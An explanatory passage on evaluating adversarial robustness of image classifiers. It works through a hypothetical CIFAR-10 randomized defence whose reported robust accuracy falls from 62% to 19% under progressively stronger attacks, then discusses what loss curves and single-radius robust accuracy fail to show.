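Suppose a CIFAR-10 defence shifts each image by a random amount, rounds its pixel values and classifies it. All the figures here are invented. The defence has 84% clean accuracy on 1,000 test images, and its designers report 62% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255. They used PGD with 20 steps of ε/10, starting from the original image, with one gradient per step and the cross-entropy loss. Their backward pass treats the shift and the rounding as if they left the image unchanged.

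An independent evaluator classifies each attacked image 100 times with fresh random values and counts the attack as successful if the network misclassifies the image in more than half the runs. The evaluator then improves the attack one change at a time.

| Change to the attack | Gradients per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 20 | 62% |
| Average ten gradients at each step | 200 | 54% |
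| Lengthen the step from ε/10 to ε/4 | 200 | 49% |
| Take 400 steps instead of 20 | 4,000 | 41% |
| Replace cross-entropy with the difference of logits | 4,000 | 37% |
| Use five random starting points | 20,000 | 35% |
| Add Square Attack on the surviving images | 20,000 | 28% |
| Correct the backward pass and repeat the attack | 20,000 more | 19% |

The sign test is the reason for the first change. Two gradients computed at the same image agree on 58% of signs, so about 70% of signs are correct if the gradients are unbiased. At that rate, the original 20 steps move a pixel an average of at most 0.8ε in the right direction, which is short of the ε limit. If the noise is Gaussian, averaging ten gradients raises the share of correct signs to about 95%.

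The evaluator next tries several step sizes. A step of ε/4 gives 49% robust accuracy, while steps of ε/10 and ε give 54% and 52%. Repeatedly doubling the number of steps lowers robust accuracy until 400 steps, and 800 steps do no better. The loss plots show that some images have a loss of almost exactly zero throughout the run, which suggests a vanished gradient. Switching the loss to the difference of logits lowers robust accuracy to 37%, and restarting the attack finds another 20 adversarial examples.

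At this point the attack appears to have converged, but Square Attack succeeds on 70 of the 350 surviving images. The evaluator suspects that the gradients are biased and inspects the backward pass. Differentiating through the random shift and using a better approximation for the rounding lowers robust accuracy to 19%. Square Attack then fails on all 190 remaining images.

The attack success rate rose from 26% to 77% without any change to the defence. The final 19% is still an upper bound. The attack also takes more computation. Hou and colleagues put each step at about two ordinary predictions, so 20,000 gradients take about as long as 40,000 predictions. In practice the evaluator would avoid much of this by attacking only the images that survived the runs needing less computation.

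Checking success with 100 fresh runs avoids underestimating the network's robustness. If a single misclassification during a 400-step attack counted as success, an image that the defence gets wrong 1% of the time by chance would count as fooled about 98% of the time, even if the attack did nothing.

### Do loss curves reveal robustness?

Loss curves are more useful for diagnosing an attack than for assessing the network. In August 2026, Durgule compared the paths of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. One network was adversarially trained at a radius of 0.1 and another at 0.2. The table shows their robust accuracy.

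| Network | Tested at ε = 0.1 | Tested at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The average loss curves of the two networks looked alike, with final values only 0.052 apart. The curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where robust accuracy differs by only about two points, so similar curves are expected. They therefore do not support Durgule's conclusion that loss curves are unreliable for telling apart networks whose robustness differs greatly. The 60-point gap Durgule points to is at ε = 0.2.

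The conclusion is still right, for the simpler reason that the same average loss can come with different error rates. An average loss of 0.4 could mean that the network classifies every image correctly with a loss of 0.4, or that it misclassifies a tenth of the images with a loss of 4 each and has almost no loss on the rest.

Durgule found a clearer separation in the number of steps before each attack succeeded. But this measure includes the images that survive all 20 steps, and their share is essentially robust accuracy under that attack. At ε = 0.1, the figures in the table imply that about 85% of the correctly classified images survive on the first network and 89% on the second, so the two distributions must mostly overlap.

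At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 was far more robust at the larger radius, even though its gradients were less stable. An evaluator should not take a smooth attack path as a sign of robustness, or an erratic one as proof that the gradients are useless. The study covers one small architecture and one dataset, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other networks.

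### What robust accuracy leaves out

Durgule's two networks look equally robust at ε = 0.1 and completely different at ε = 0.2, so testing at a single radius can mislead. Scionis and colleagues found the same problem with ten ImageNet networks, all of which moved by at least two places in the ranking when the L-infinity radius was varied.

Robustness to one kind of change also may not carry over to another. One CIFAR-10 network in their tests, trained against L-infinity attacks, kept 66.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 but only 7.8% under a limit of 12 on the sum of absolute pixel changes. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a sum of about 96, so the sum limit allows much less total change, but the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels. Another network, trained against attacks under the sum limit, kept 51.7% at 12 but only 35.7% under the L-infinity limit of 8/255. Neither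 limit covers rotations, changes of lighting or objects placed in the scene.

Finally, an attack cannot guarantee robustness the way formal verification can, because verification also covers changes that no current attack can find. RobustBench accepts verified networks but mostly measures resistance to attacks. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large radii. But of the nine MNIST networks they tested with AutoAttack, the verified network described earlier had the highest robust accuracy.
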